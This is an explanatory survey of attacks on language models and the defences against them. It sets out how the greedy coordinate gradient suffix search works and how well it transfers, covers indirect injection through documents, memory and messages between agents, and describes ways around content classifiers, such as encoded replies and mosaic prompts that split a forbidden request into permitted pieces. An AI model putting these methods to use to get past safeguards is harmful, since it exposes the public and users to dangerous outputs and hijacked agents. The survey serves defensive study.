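# Prompt injection, jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes: what defences at a language model's input cover, and what they miss when models feed each other

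## The standard attacks and the defences placed in front of a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and coding tools on these models, and people attack those products by writing text for the model to read. Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, prompt injections or adversarial suffixes. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or developer's. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to make a model comply.

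Developers have mostly responded with front-door defences, which are checks or training meant to stop hostile text where it enters a single deployed model, or harmful text where it leaves. These suit a chatbot with one user and one text box. Many newer products are agents, models that run in a loop with tools, so their output causes actions such as sending an email or running a program. Some agents work in groups, in which an orchestrator divides a task among subagents that report back. The harness, the ordinary software around an agent, passes it text, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. One model's output then becomes another's input, and the text that does the damage may never reach a defence placed at one model's input or output.

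### One sequence of tokens

The harness combines a model's input into a single text. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, divides this input into three parts: a system prompt *s* from the developer, a message *u* from the user, and data segments *d*, which may hold web pages, documents, tool results, stored memories or the replies of subagents. The model should obey *s* and *u* and treat *d* as material to work on, but nothing in the model enforces this. An ordinary program has separate interfaces for different kinds of input, whereas an agent holds them all in one context with text markers in between (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*), so untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

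Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such cure because they only ever predict the next token. The post gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that line as an instruction.

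Model vendors rank sources of text by authority. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the trainer's hard rules come first, then the system prompt, the developer and the user. Tool outputs, web pages, automatically saved memories and messages from subagents have no authority. The ranking therefore covers text from other agents, but models learn to follow it through training and can fail to do so.

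### Who attacks, and how

In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who controls the input directly (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026), and the target is the model's safety training. In the simplest kind of prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker defeats, which is the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. Jailbreaks usually aim to produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections target particular people, whose private data an agent could leak or whose files it could delete.

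A prompt injection is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. It is direct when the attacker types it in as a user to override the developer's instructions, so attacks can't be neatly divided by who the attacker is. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of hosted models, separates the two by the boundary they cross, which is between developer and user for direct injection and between instructions and data for indirect injection. Surveys disagree about how injection relates to jailbreaking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) allows that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of injection. Damianakis and Psounis hold that neither contains the other, and their examples are persuasive. A customer who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has broken the shop's rules but none of the model's safety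 rules. A role-play trick sent to a bare model with no system prompt is a jailbreak, but there is no application instruction for it to override.

Unlike "prompt injection" and "jailbreak", the term "adversarial suffix" describes how an attacker finds the text. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, audited 932 papers on attacks and classified the best-known search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient, as a method of generating attacks rather than a type of attack. The algorithm went by 29 different names across 376 of the papers. Suffix search began with jailbreaks but is also used for injection. Of the 37 injection papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 used automated optimisation to produce the hostile text.

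### Four families of front-door defence

The easiest defence is to add text to the prompt. Developers add instructions telling the model to ignore commands in the data, or put delimiters around the data to show the model where it starts and stops. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks text in this way. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

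Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. They generate attacks and train the model to respond correctly to them, hoping that it will also resist attacks that were not in the training data. Among the systems that Nasr and colleagues examined, Circuit Breakers uses this approach mainly against jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign use it against prompt injections.

A guard model is a separate classifier or language model that labels text as safe or unsafe before or after the main model handles it. An input guard can block a request or strip a suspicious passage from a web page, and an output guard checks the reply before releasing it. A full language model catches subtler attacks but adds an extra model call each time, so some developers use small classifiers instead.

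One family of defences uses hidden test signals. The defender gives a model a small task with a secret answer, such as repeating a random code, and places the untrusted text after it. If the model returns the code, the text probably contained no instruction strong enough to distract the model. Otherwise, the defender discards the text. DataSentinel, which Damianakis and Psounis list among the detectors that need no access to a model's internals, works this way.

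All four families act on one model's input, output or weights. Wang and colleagues sorted 41 papers on injection defences by where the defence intervenes. In 25 of them, the defence acts on the text or the model. The other 16 describe defences that limit what an agent may do, regardless of what text it has read.

### Attack success rate

Researchers score attacks and defences by attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ widely. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, each with a different email assistant, and attackers try 50 injections on each. If one injection works on each assistant, the rate per attempt is 2% (10 of 500), but the rate per scenario is 100%. If all ten successful injections had hit the same assistant, the rate per attempt would still be 2%, but the rate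 per scenario would be 10%.

Published figures show the same spread. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. In a separate contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, human attackers succeeded in every scenario. These results are compatible because the 2% is a rate per attempt, and attackers can try many times. If each try had an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2%, that is 64% after 50 tries and 87% after 100. Real tries are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others, but a low rate per attempt still offers little protection when attackers can easily try again.

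The measured success rate also depends on the kind of attacker. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences from across the four families. The formal measure in Damianakis and Psounis is stricter than either kind of test because it takes the highest probability of success over every string the attacker could insert, so a defence fails if even one string works reliably.

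### What the defences take for granted

Front-door defences rest on four assumptions, which their designers do not always write down.

A guard reads only the text that passes through it, so the developer must know where text enters the system. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a jailbreak defence, is explicitly limited to attackers who act through the user's input box. Attacks through retrieved documents, tools or agent environments are out of scope. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but it becomes a problem when a product that takes in text from a dozen places relies on the result.

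Damianakis and Psounis model the attacker as either the end user or an external party who controls some data that the system later reads. In their model, the system's own components may be manipulated, but none of them is the attacker.

A guard model given only a passage of text cannot reliably identify an attack, because the passage may not show who wrote it or what it will set in motion. "Forward the invoice to this address" is a normal request from a user but an attack when it sits in a stranger's web page. Telling the two apart takes provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what has influenced it. Wording is a poor substitute. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can always rephrase, and Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token strings at around 10^250.

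*DoubtProbe* counts an attack as successful when the target model produces an unsafe response, which suits a chatbot better than an agent. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), an attacker can disturb an agent's choice of tools while its final answer stays harmless, so a guard on the output detects nothing. When several models run in a row, the harmful act may come from one that has no guard.

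### How usual this picture is

Most published research fits it. Iyer and colleagues found jailbreaks in 712 of their 932 papers and prompt injection in 192. The papers came from one company's database with no published rules for inclusion, so the exact proportions deserve some caution. They also checked three leading benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, against a grid of 24 combinations of target and technique. Together the benchmarks covered at most six. HarmBench tests jailbreaks and shares no combination with the other two, which both test indirect injection against agents. In the review by Wang and colleagues, two of the 37 attack papers targeted a system of several agents. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) has a category for attacks that run from model to model, but it contains only model extraction, in which someone copies a proprietary model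 by querying it.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts 26 papers on multi-agent and ecosystem attacks in a corpus of 116. The literature is still thin on slow attacks against the upper layers of agent systems, which build up across sessions or have no single moment of attack. These account for 9 of the survey's 144 classifications. One person did all the classifying.

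Guidance for practitioners has split in two. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued its current Top 10 for LLM applications in August 2026. The ranking draws on thousands of real incidents, according to OWASP (2026). Prompt injection is first, as in every earlier edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the next four, in order, as leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency (a model with more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs), supply chain risks, and the poisoning of data or models. The lower half covers uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the system prompt, weaknesses in the vector stores used for retrieval, and unsafe handling of a model's output. Traffic between models does not appear in any of the ten titles.

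Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. OWASP now advises developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will fail and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

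OWASP covers risks from agents that call tools and carry memory between sessions in a separate list, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from a company that sells security testing. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced that list, which includes memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. The entry on communication still concerns an outside adversary. It covers unauthenticated or unprotected messages that allow spoofing or injection, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Authentication stops an impostor, but not a genuine agent that passes on hostile text it picked up elsewhere.

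### The channels between models

An inter-model channel is any route by which one model's output reaches another model. Each puts some of the four assumptions in doubt.

| Channel | What travels along it | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Tasks from an orchestrator, reports from subagents, requests between equals | The adversary is outside: the sender is part of the system. A slanted report may also contain nothing recognisably hostile. |
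| Shared files | Code, notes and documents that several agents read and write | There is a known entrance: text gets in wherever any agent can write. |
| Memory | Notes that an agent saves and a later session loads | There is a known entrance: the text may pass a check weeks before it has any effect. |
| Agent descriptions | An agent's account of its own abilities, which others read when choosing a partner | The adversary is outside: the text comes from a prospective partner and looks like configuration. |
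| Training data | One model's outputs, used to train another | Hostile text is recognisable, and the guarded model is where the harm occurs: the effect appears in a different model, after training. |

Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Damianakis and Psounis regard injection between agents, poisoned memory and poisoned tool descriptions as new channels for familiar constructions. Chu argues that the agent threat surface is more than a larger version of the old one, because steps that were each authorised can combine to cause harm. If Damianakis and Psounis are right, a developer could do much to protect a system by installing the existing guards on every channel. That would address attacks whose entry point is unknown, though it would slow the system somewhat. It would help much less against a false report in ordinary prose, which their taxonomy does not cover because it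 classifies only text that carries an injected instruction.

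## Adversarial suffixes: the greedy coordinate gradient attack

Before 2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and automated searches for them rarely worked on models with safety training. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fairly simple search that did work, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It puts a row of filler tokens after a harmful request and replaces them one at a time until the model complies. The resulting suffix is usually gibberish. GCG needs access to a model's weights, but some of its suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights were secret.

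### How the search works

Zou and colleagues scored each suffix by the probability that the model would begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, since a model that has started this way tends to carry on. Scoring the probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, because most requests have many possible answers and a suffix tuned to one of them would be useless for other requests. The target includes the restatement because a suffix could otherwise get a "Sure" by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

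The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

*L* = −log *p*(target phrase | system prompt, request, suffix)

where the probability of the phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The request stays fixed and only the suffix changes.

An attacker can adjust a pixel in an image slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token. Models in the LLaMA family that Zou and colleagues attacked have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so testing every possible swap in a 20-token suffix would take 640,000 runs of the model for a single improvement. GCG narrows the choice with gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to a small change in each input. Each step of the loop goes as follows:

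1. Compute the gradient at every position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much putting it there would lower the loss.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from that pool.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes and measure the true loss of each.
5. Keep the best one and start again.

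The fourth step is necessary because a gradient is only reliable for small changes, and a swap is a large one. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but picked one position in advance and tested swaps only there. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG made the small open model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string in 88% of test cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

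Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps of 512 evaluations each, so a 20-token suffix took 256,000 evaluations, not counting the gradients. Tuning against two models at once roughly doubles that. The attacker can make up for this computation by reusing the suffix on other requests. To find reusable suffixes, Zou and colleagues summed the loss over 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. One such suffix worked on 98% of 100 unseen requests to Vicuna-7B, and another on 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

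### Transfer to closed models

Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to requests to closed commercial models. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded. The last column counts a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked on it.

| Target | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
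| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The PaLM 2 figures overstate how often a single reply complied, since a request counted as a success if any of eight sampled replies did. The GPT-3.5 figures may be high partly because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and its imitator. In some runs, the transfer rate rose for the first half of the search and then fell as the suffix became too specialised to the models it was tuned on.

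### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

The first responses to the attack came within weeks. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested several simple defences in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, and the two that did best both relied on how strange the suffixes look as text.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

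log perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are given the tokens before them. GCG suffixes score higher than ordinary prose because hardly any of their tokens are plausible in context. A perplexity filter rejects prompts that score above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in the test set, so only a suffix could push one of these requests over it. Across five open models, at most 1% of the attacks got past the filter.

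The filter also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a version that checked the text in ten-token windows rejected about 9%. Jain and colleagues judged these rates too high to reject suspicious prompts outright, and suggested passing them to a further defence.

They then added perplexity to the attacker's loss, so the search had to find a suffix that was both effective and natural, which GCG struggled to do. At the highest perplexity weight where the attack was still of some use, nearly every suffix passed the plain filter but only 20% passed the windowed one. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat.

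In the paraphrasing defence, a second model rewrites each prompt before the main model sees it. The rewrite is meant to keep the meaning of the request but lose the exact tokens of the suffix. With GPT-3.5 doing the rewriting, the share of attacks that succeeded on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without a suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, against 31% without a suffix. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, but Alpaca complied with 95% of the requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing removed the suffix's effect but did little to stop harmful requests that worked without one. It also made the models' answers to harmless prompts worse, by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco.

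Both ideas are still in use. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tests its own attack against a perplexity filter that scores prompts with GPT-2, a small, old model, because commercial services don't reveal their own models' token probabilities. It also tests the attack against SmoothLLM, which makes six copies of a prompt and randomly swaps 10% of the characters in each, since a small change in spelling often breaks a suffix.

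Attackers responded by searching for readable text. One version of AutoDAN builds its string from left to right and favours tokens that make sense in context. COLD-Attack, which *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes, searches for prompts that meet requirements such as fluency. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared GCG and AutoDAN strings on 100 prompt injection cases against agents built on small open models. A perplexity filter flagged 65% of the cases with GCG strings but only 1% of those with AutoDAN strings. With the filter in place, switching from GCG to AutoDAN raised the share of successful cases from 24% to 76% on a Vicuna agent and from 22% to 61% on a Llama 3 agent. The difficulty that Jain and colleagues found in 2023 came mostly from a weak search algorithm, and better algorithms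 removed it.

### GCG against agents in 2026

Google DeepMind stopped using GCG in its tests of Gemini after early trials, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A simpler search, which adds random tokens and keeps those that raise the attack's chance of success, found working injections more efficiently and needed no gradients.

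The most thorough recent assessment is *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's email, banking, travel and messaging tools, and paired 20 user tasks with attacker goals to make 80 test scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the simulated environment as the attacker wanted, for example by making the agent send an email. This is harder than getting a chatbot to start its reply with "Sure", because the agent must call the right tool with the right details.

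They adapted GCG to target a plain statement of intent, such as a promise to delete certain files, which worked better than targeting the code of the tool call. They also put 15 tuned tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. In a trial on office tasks, this succeeded in about 14% of attempts, compared with about 3% when all 30 tokens came after the instruction, as in the original attack. Each search ran for 800 steps of 256 candidates, or 204,800 evaluations, close to the number Zou and colleagues used.

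GCG succeeded in 23% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when tuned to a single scenario, and in 24% when tuned to work across many. A rival method, in which a language model writes injections in plain English and revises them after seeing how the target responds, succeeded in about 45% of attempts in both settings. Each search for a single scenario took 0.6 hours with this method and 1.5 hours with GCG.

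Hofer and colleagues ran a more damaging test for GCG, replacing its gradient-based proposals with random ones and changing nothing else. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the standard version in about 25%. The attacker needed the model's weights to compute the gradients, but in this setting the gradients seem to have contributed nothing.

Transfer was also weaker. The next table shows how often the strings tuned on Qwen3-4B succeeded against seven other models, as a percentage of attempts.

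| Target | Tuned to one scenario | Tuned across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The source figures are higher than the overall results because this test used only scenarios in which GCG had already worked at least once. Size made some difference, but a Qwen model almost 60 times larger than the source was still far easier to attack than any model from another developer. The last row is not evidence about suffixes alone, because GPT-5 also resisted the plain-English attacks. Those succeeded in under 5% of attempts, although the best of them succeeded at least once in 30% of scenarios. Hofer and colleagues tuned their strings on one model, whereas Zou and colleagues used up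 to four, which may help transfer. Newer suffix attacks trained by reinforcement learning reportedly do transfer to several frontier models.

### Whether a suffix survives another model's rewrite

In a chain of agents, the model an attacker is targeting may never see the attacker's text. For example, a subagent may read a web page and write a summary, and the orchestrator then reads only the summary. A string that depends on its exact tokens should work poorly once it has been summarised. A limited literature search found no experiment that tested this directly by tuning a suffix for one agent and having a different agent summarise it during ordinary work, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

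The closest test is the paraphrasing one by Zhan and colleagues. Each injection was a plain instruction with a tuned string attached. When a model paraphrased the text first, ordinary GCG injections succeeded in 53% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 8% on the Llama agent. With no string and no defence, the plain instruction had succeeded in 56% and 9% of cases. Paraphrasing apparently removed the string's effect but left the instruction almost as effective as before.

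An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can do better. Jain and colleagues tuned a prompt that made a paraphraser return a ten-token adversarial string unchanged. Zhan and colleagues built this into a full attack with two strings, one to steer the agent and one to make the paraphraser reproduce the first. The success rate rose to 79% on Vicuna and 54% on Llama. But these attackers had the weights of every model involved, and the paraphraser was the same model as the agent. Attacking a chain of unfamiliar commercial models is much harder, and the attacker has to tune for each additional rewrite.

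Agents often pass along files, code and quoted emails unchanged, so rewriting offers no protection there. A suffix can still fail because models split text into tokens differently. Even with a single model, Hofer and colleagues had to discard candidate strings that turned into different tokens when the model read them back as text.

A suffix also doesn't have to be passed on intact if it manipulates the first model, because that model can then mislead the others in its own words. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) tested tuned suffixes on groups of 2 to 101 agents. The manipulated answers were often grammatical and plausible, and they could mislead other agents even when people found them unconvincing. A perplexity filter between the agents would be unlikely to flag such an answer.

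Instructions that work through their meaning are much more robust to paraphrasing. *GitInject* (2026) tested two attacks on a coding agent that reviews software changes, planting each instruction either in the project's configuration file or in the description of a proposed change. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote ten paraphrases of each. All 20 paraphrases worked in the configuration file and all 20 failed in the description, matching the originals. Success in these tests depended only on the instruction's location, but they covered one workflow and one target model, with a single run per paraphrase.

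*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), a study of self-copying prompts, tested how well hostile instructions survive summarising, paraphrasing and compression. Instructions optimised to survive these changes kept more of their intent than ordinary ones, but exact wording was still easily lost. The paper gives no figures for this trend. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) simulated a pipeline of ten agents and found that plain-language injections travelled four to six steps from agent to agent with each of the three recent models tested.

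Developers could deliberately paraphrase every message between agents. This would probably stop most suffixes, but it could also make the models' answers worse. In *PARASITE* (2025), which plants hostile text in a system prompt, paraphrasing cut a model's score on harmless questions from 41.6 to 22.8 in one test, and it did not stop the paper's own readable attack. GPT-5 recognised an older, gibberish style of suffix about 81% of the time without any paraphrasing.

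More careful paraphrasing can't fix this, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning. *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (2025) rewrote documents in a hesitant tone so that agents reading them would keep rechecking their work. The documents contained no commands. When a Gemini model paraphrased them, it kept the hesitation, treating a remark that the documentation was fragmentary as a fact to preserve.

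## Jailbreaks: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Perplexity filters and paraphrasing work against suffixes because suffixes are oddly worded. A guard model can instead judge what a text is about, however it is phrased. The best-documented guard of this kind comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that check Claude's inputs and outputs.

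The classifiers mainly target the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic is most concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice trying to make such a weapon would need correct answers at many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works occasionally is much less useful than one that works every time.

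### From a written list to two classifiers

The developers start with a constitution, a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes naming common medicines and explaining school chemistry. The forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed list is there to stop the classifiers from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

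A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and another program prompts a model to invent new attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless text collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new data, which is much faster than collecting examples by hand.

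Two language models learn from this data. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and blocks attempts to obtain forbidden content. It also learns to block prompts that set up a code between user and model, since a coded reply could get past a check on the output.

The output classifier scores the reply while the main model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given only the part written so far. The training loss is

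*L* = λ × *L*(next token) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(harmful | the first *k* tokens))

where *y* is the label of the full reply, BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises confident wrong predictions, and the sum runs over every *k* from the first token to the last. The next-token term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier working as a language model. Late in training, the prediction for each prefix becomes the highest score so far, to match how the system works in use: once a score passes the threshold, the reply stops and the user sees no more of it. Users don't have to wait for a check on the finished text, which matters in a chat product.

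### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two different systems, and summaries often run the results together.

Anthropic tested the first, a prototype, in a bug bounty. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unguarded model typically covered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,200 to 7,400.

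None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none had more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, until Anthropic found a bug in the software around the output classifier that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

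The prototype achieved these results while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a commercial chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that touched on many of the expected points but were of little use.

The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal itself, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' simple model of a weapons project as a chain of steps partly addresses this objection. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and someone who gets six answers from Claude may find the other four elsewhere.

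Anthropic could afford to run the second system, which used classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

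The test included kinds of attack absent from the training data, but it was static, so the bounty is a better guide than the 4.4% to how well the classifiers resist a determined human.

Other guard models do much worse even on known attacks. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran published jailbreaks against three old, weakly protected models. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 69% to 73% of them, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 33% to 40%. The prompts and target models differ from Anthropic's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

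### Public attacks and later versions

The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions. An unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says that the system withstood attacks for five days. Of 339 active participants, four eventually got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a true universal jailbreak. A private bounty followed in the spring. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced that participants would move on to the classifiers guarding a new model, Claude Opus 4.

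Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. Further testing had exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long prompt, and they could get the model to reply in terms that seemed innocent to a classifier that hadn't read the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two attacks of this sort. The gap between the two attack scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find versions that harm the model's answers less.

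They fixed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. They then reduced the compute in two stages. First, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes the numbers Claude has already computed internally for each token, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. This takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines both scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

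In the table below, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got past the guard on more than five of eight questions and drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
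| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new architecture uses far less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on very few jailbreaks. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four, so finding only one could be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new architecture.

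As of January 2026, nobody in the bounty had found a universal jailbreak for the final version, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Nobody in the bounty had found one for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the bounty later broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort. Breaking the classifiers now takes skilled people a long time, and the protection adds very little overhead.

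### What a content classifier judges

The classifiers cover whole categories of dangerous content. The output classifier is designed to detect information about nerve agents in a reply, whether the request arrives as a role-play, a translation or a GCG suffix. Injected instructions often contain no comparable telltale content for a detector to look for.

The classifiers cover only what is on the list, and only within a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and left other uses open. The exchange classifier checks the prompt and reply together rather than the reply alone, but it is still limited to one conversation with one model. Someone could ask for half of a recipe today and get the other half in a new conversation tomorrow, or from a different company's model, without either conversation containing anything forbidden.

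### Forbidden results from permitted pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) turned this worry into a general argument in *Position*, a paper on the fundamental limits of censoring language models. They describe any filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set *P*, and otherwise returns something else from *P*, such as a refusal. They then look for forbidden content that such a filter must let through.

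Encryption is one way around an output filter. Suppose a user can tell the model to encode its answer with any reversible scheme. For every innocent text, some scheme turns a forbidden text into it, so a filter that reads only the output can't distinguish the innocent text from the disguised one and would have to block everything to be safe. This argument applies only partly to Anthropic's exchange classifier, which also reads the prompt, where the user would normally have to explain the scheme. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the proof covers only output filters, but add that no general procedure can work out what every program-like instruction in a prompt will do.

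Their other route needs no disguise. They call it a mosaic prompt. A forbidden text *w* can be written as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where each *e* is a permitted piece and *S* is the structure that fits them together. Their example is spyware that records what a victim types. It needs an email asking someone to open an attachment, a function that logs keystrokes and a function that sends a file to a server. Programmers and office workers have honest reasons to ask for each of these. The attacker requests them in separate conversations and assembles them at home, and the filter never handles *w* at all.

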